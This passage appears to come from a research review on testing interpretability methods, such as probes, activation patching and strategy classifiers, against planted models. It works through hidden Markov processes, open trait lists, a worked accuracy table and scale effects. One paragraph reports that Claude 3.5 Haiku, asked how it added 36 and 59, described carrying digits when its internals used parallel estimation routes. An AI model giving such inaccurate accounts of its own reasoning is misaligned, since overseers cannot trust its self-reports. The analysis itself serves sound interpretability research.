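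A probe could read the bigram quantity well in two kinds of process, but patching that quantity had different effects. In the first kind, the hidden state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy, so a good prediction depends on a long history. Patching the bigram quantity there had essentially no effect. In the second kind, the last symbol nearly identifies the state, and patching the bigram quantity steered the model nearly as well as patching the oracle's belief did. A classifier that used only probes could have labelled the model "bigram" in both cases and been wrong in the first.

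A similar gap appeared in OLMo-2-1B, where a probe could decode the oracle's belief accurately but no patch succeeded, even when it replaced the whole activation. Replacing the whole activation at the last layer necessarily transfers the model's own prediction from the other run. At least part of this failure must therefore come from OLMo's predictions differing from the oracle's, rather than from the model failing to use the information.

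Of the three candidates, the n-gram method had the strongest effect across both kinds of process. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models rely on a limited window of recent symbols and do not carry out the best possible inference. But the evidence favours the n-gram method mainly in the slow, noisy processes. In the other kind, patching worked for all three candidates, presumably because they make nearly the same predictions.

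Another limit is that the patches for the n-gram method changed its output, the score for each possible next symbol. Their success shows that the model's prediction resembles an n-gram prediction, but it is weaker evidence about the steps behind that prediction. The researchers also proved that transformers can implement both the n-gram and spectral methods. Transformers built from those proofs could serve as planted models for testing whether the probes and patches pick the right candidate.

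### Several strategies in one model

The hidden Markov results suggest that a model can need different labels on different inputs, and other evidence supports this. Li, Fan and colleagues found that Qwen-3-32B spent 10.5% of its reasoning on verification in olympiad-level problems and 55.9% in grade-school problems. In Basu and Chakraborty's removal test, taking out a sentence changed Nemotron-Ultra's answer 6% of the time when it judged film reviews and 89% when it solved mathematics problems. A classifier tested on one kind of input could be unreliable on another, even for the same model.

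A model can also use several strategies on a single input. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using parallel routes. One estimates the sum, and another works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

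A classifier that relied on this explanation would label the strategy "carrying". One that examined the model's internals might detect the rough estimate, but an estimate alone can't produce exactly 95. The model combines strategies, so no label from a list of single strategies would describe it correctly.

Interventions can also miss a combined strategy. If either of two routes is enough to produce the answer, disabling only one doesn't change the answer, so testing them separately would make both seem irrelevant. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with sentences that have more than one sufficient cause.

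Most planted models can't test any of this because each contains only one algorithm, and Anders and Garriga-Alonso's transformers with several circuits use a different circuit for each task. A better test would plant two algorithms for the same task, make both contribute to the answer, and pass only classifiers that report both. Even then, as with the small XOR network, more than one description might pass every test.

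### Strategies on nobody's list

Fixed lists of reasoning behaviours omit some behaviours. *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) builds an open list instead. A language model compares traces that two reasoning models wrote for the same question and describes the differences. These descriptions become features for a simple classifier that predicts which model wrote a new trace. When the classifier makes a mistake, the language model looks at the traces involved and proposes more features.

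This method distinguished Qwen3-32B from Qwen3-0.6B with 80% to 93% accuracy on five datasets. In comparisons between sizes of Qwen3, it was on average 11.7% more accurate than a classifier that used a fixed list of behaviours. One feature it found, writing out a molecule's structural formula to examine the bonds, was not on the fixed list.

The researchers know for certain which model wrote each trace, but this doesn't tell them which strategy the model used. Two models might solve a problem the same way but phrase it differently, and the classifier could tell them apart by their phrasing. The method is therefore better at suggesting strategies to add to a list than at showing that a model uses them.

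The cost of an incomplete list can be large. Suppose a classifier chooses between strategies A and B, and is 95% accurate on planted models of each. Someone applies it to 1,000 runs of a natural model, 600 of which use neither strategy:

| True strategy | Assigned: A | Assigned: B | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| B | 10 | 190 | 200 |
| Neither | 450 | 150 | 600 |

The classifier works as well on A and B as it did in testing, but only 380 of its 1,000 labels are correct. If *u* is the share of runs that use unlisted strategies, its accuracy is 0.95 × (1 − *u*), which is 38% here. The label A is correct for 190 of the 650 runs that receive it (29%), and B is correct for 190 of 350 (54%). No one could have predicted this difference from the original test, because it depends on which of the two strategies the unlisted runs resemble.

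Suppose the classifier can also output "none of these", and does so for 80% of the unlisted runs and 10% of the listed ones. It then rejects 480 runs correctly and 40 wrongly. If it is still 95% accurate on the remaining 360 listed runs, it gets 342 of them right. Its overall accuracy rises to 82%, and 71% of its A and B labels are correct. But the 80% would have to be measured on planted strategies that are not on the classifier's list, and natural strategies that nobody has thought of might be harder to reject.

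### The difference in size

Language models are also larger than planted models. Even for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and is tiny by current standards, the full D-RASP program would have about 6 × 10³² lines by Huang and colleagues' method of counting. Their pruning avoids writing out the full program, so a translation may still be possible, but a method has to search many more routes than in a four-layer model.

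Larger models may also behave differently from smaller ones. In the shuffled-trace test, sentence order affected Qwen3-8B's attention more than Qwen3-0.6B's. Chen, Mao and colleagues found that traces from Qwen3 models were easier to tell apart when the models differed more in size. The smaller models more often repeated the same evaluation or kept switching between hypotheses. A signature found in small models could therefore be missing from a larger one that performs the same task.

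Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple program, because its training data is so varied, but they suggest that it might contain readable programs for particular tasks. One candidate is the induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. Their string-copying models use this mechanism, and researchers have also found it in language models. Tests on small planted models are more relevant when a natural model contains a part like this.

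### When failure on a planted model counts

A common reply is that a method's failure on a planted model is still informative. Gupta and colleagues used this argument to defend InterpBench's small transformers as a worst-case test. The argument works when the planted model contains everything the method needs and presents the same problem in an easier form.

Ma and Sojoudi's depth-first model would be a fair test of Bogdan and colleagues' attention-blocking method. After the trace S, B, A, B, S, the model goes to C because B already appears in the trace. If an experimenter blocks attention to both appearances of B, the model should score B and C equally. If the blocking test showed no effect, it would have missed a dependency that we know exists. The test performs the same operation on a language model, so there would be little reason to trust it there.

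The same two-layer transformer would be a poor test of receiver heads. Bogdan and colleagues found these heads mostly in the later layers of a 48-layer model, and they may exist only where a model has to keep track of a long argument. Finding none in the two-layer transformer would be weak evidence about whether they identify important sentences in a language model.

The mixed results for exact patching on the name-completion task suggest that the failure also has to come from the method itself. Researchers can check this by changing the training or the intervention and seeing whether the failure persists.

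Episode labels and open lists of traits can't be tested this way yet, because they need traces in ordinary language, which compiled models don't write. Valmeekam and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen3-8B wrote its maze searches in sentences, but its makers knew only which search the sentences followed, not what the model's layers computed. A proper test would need a model that writes ordinary sentences and whose layers carry out a known algorithm.
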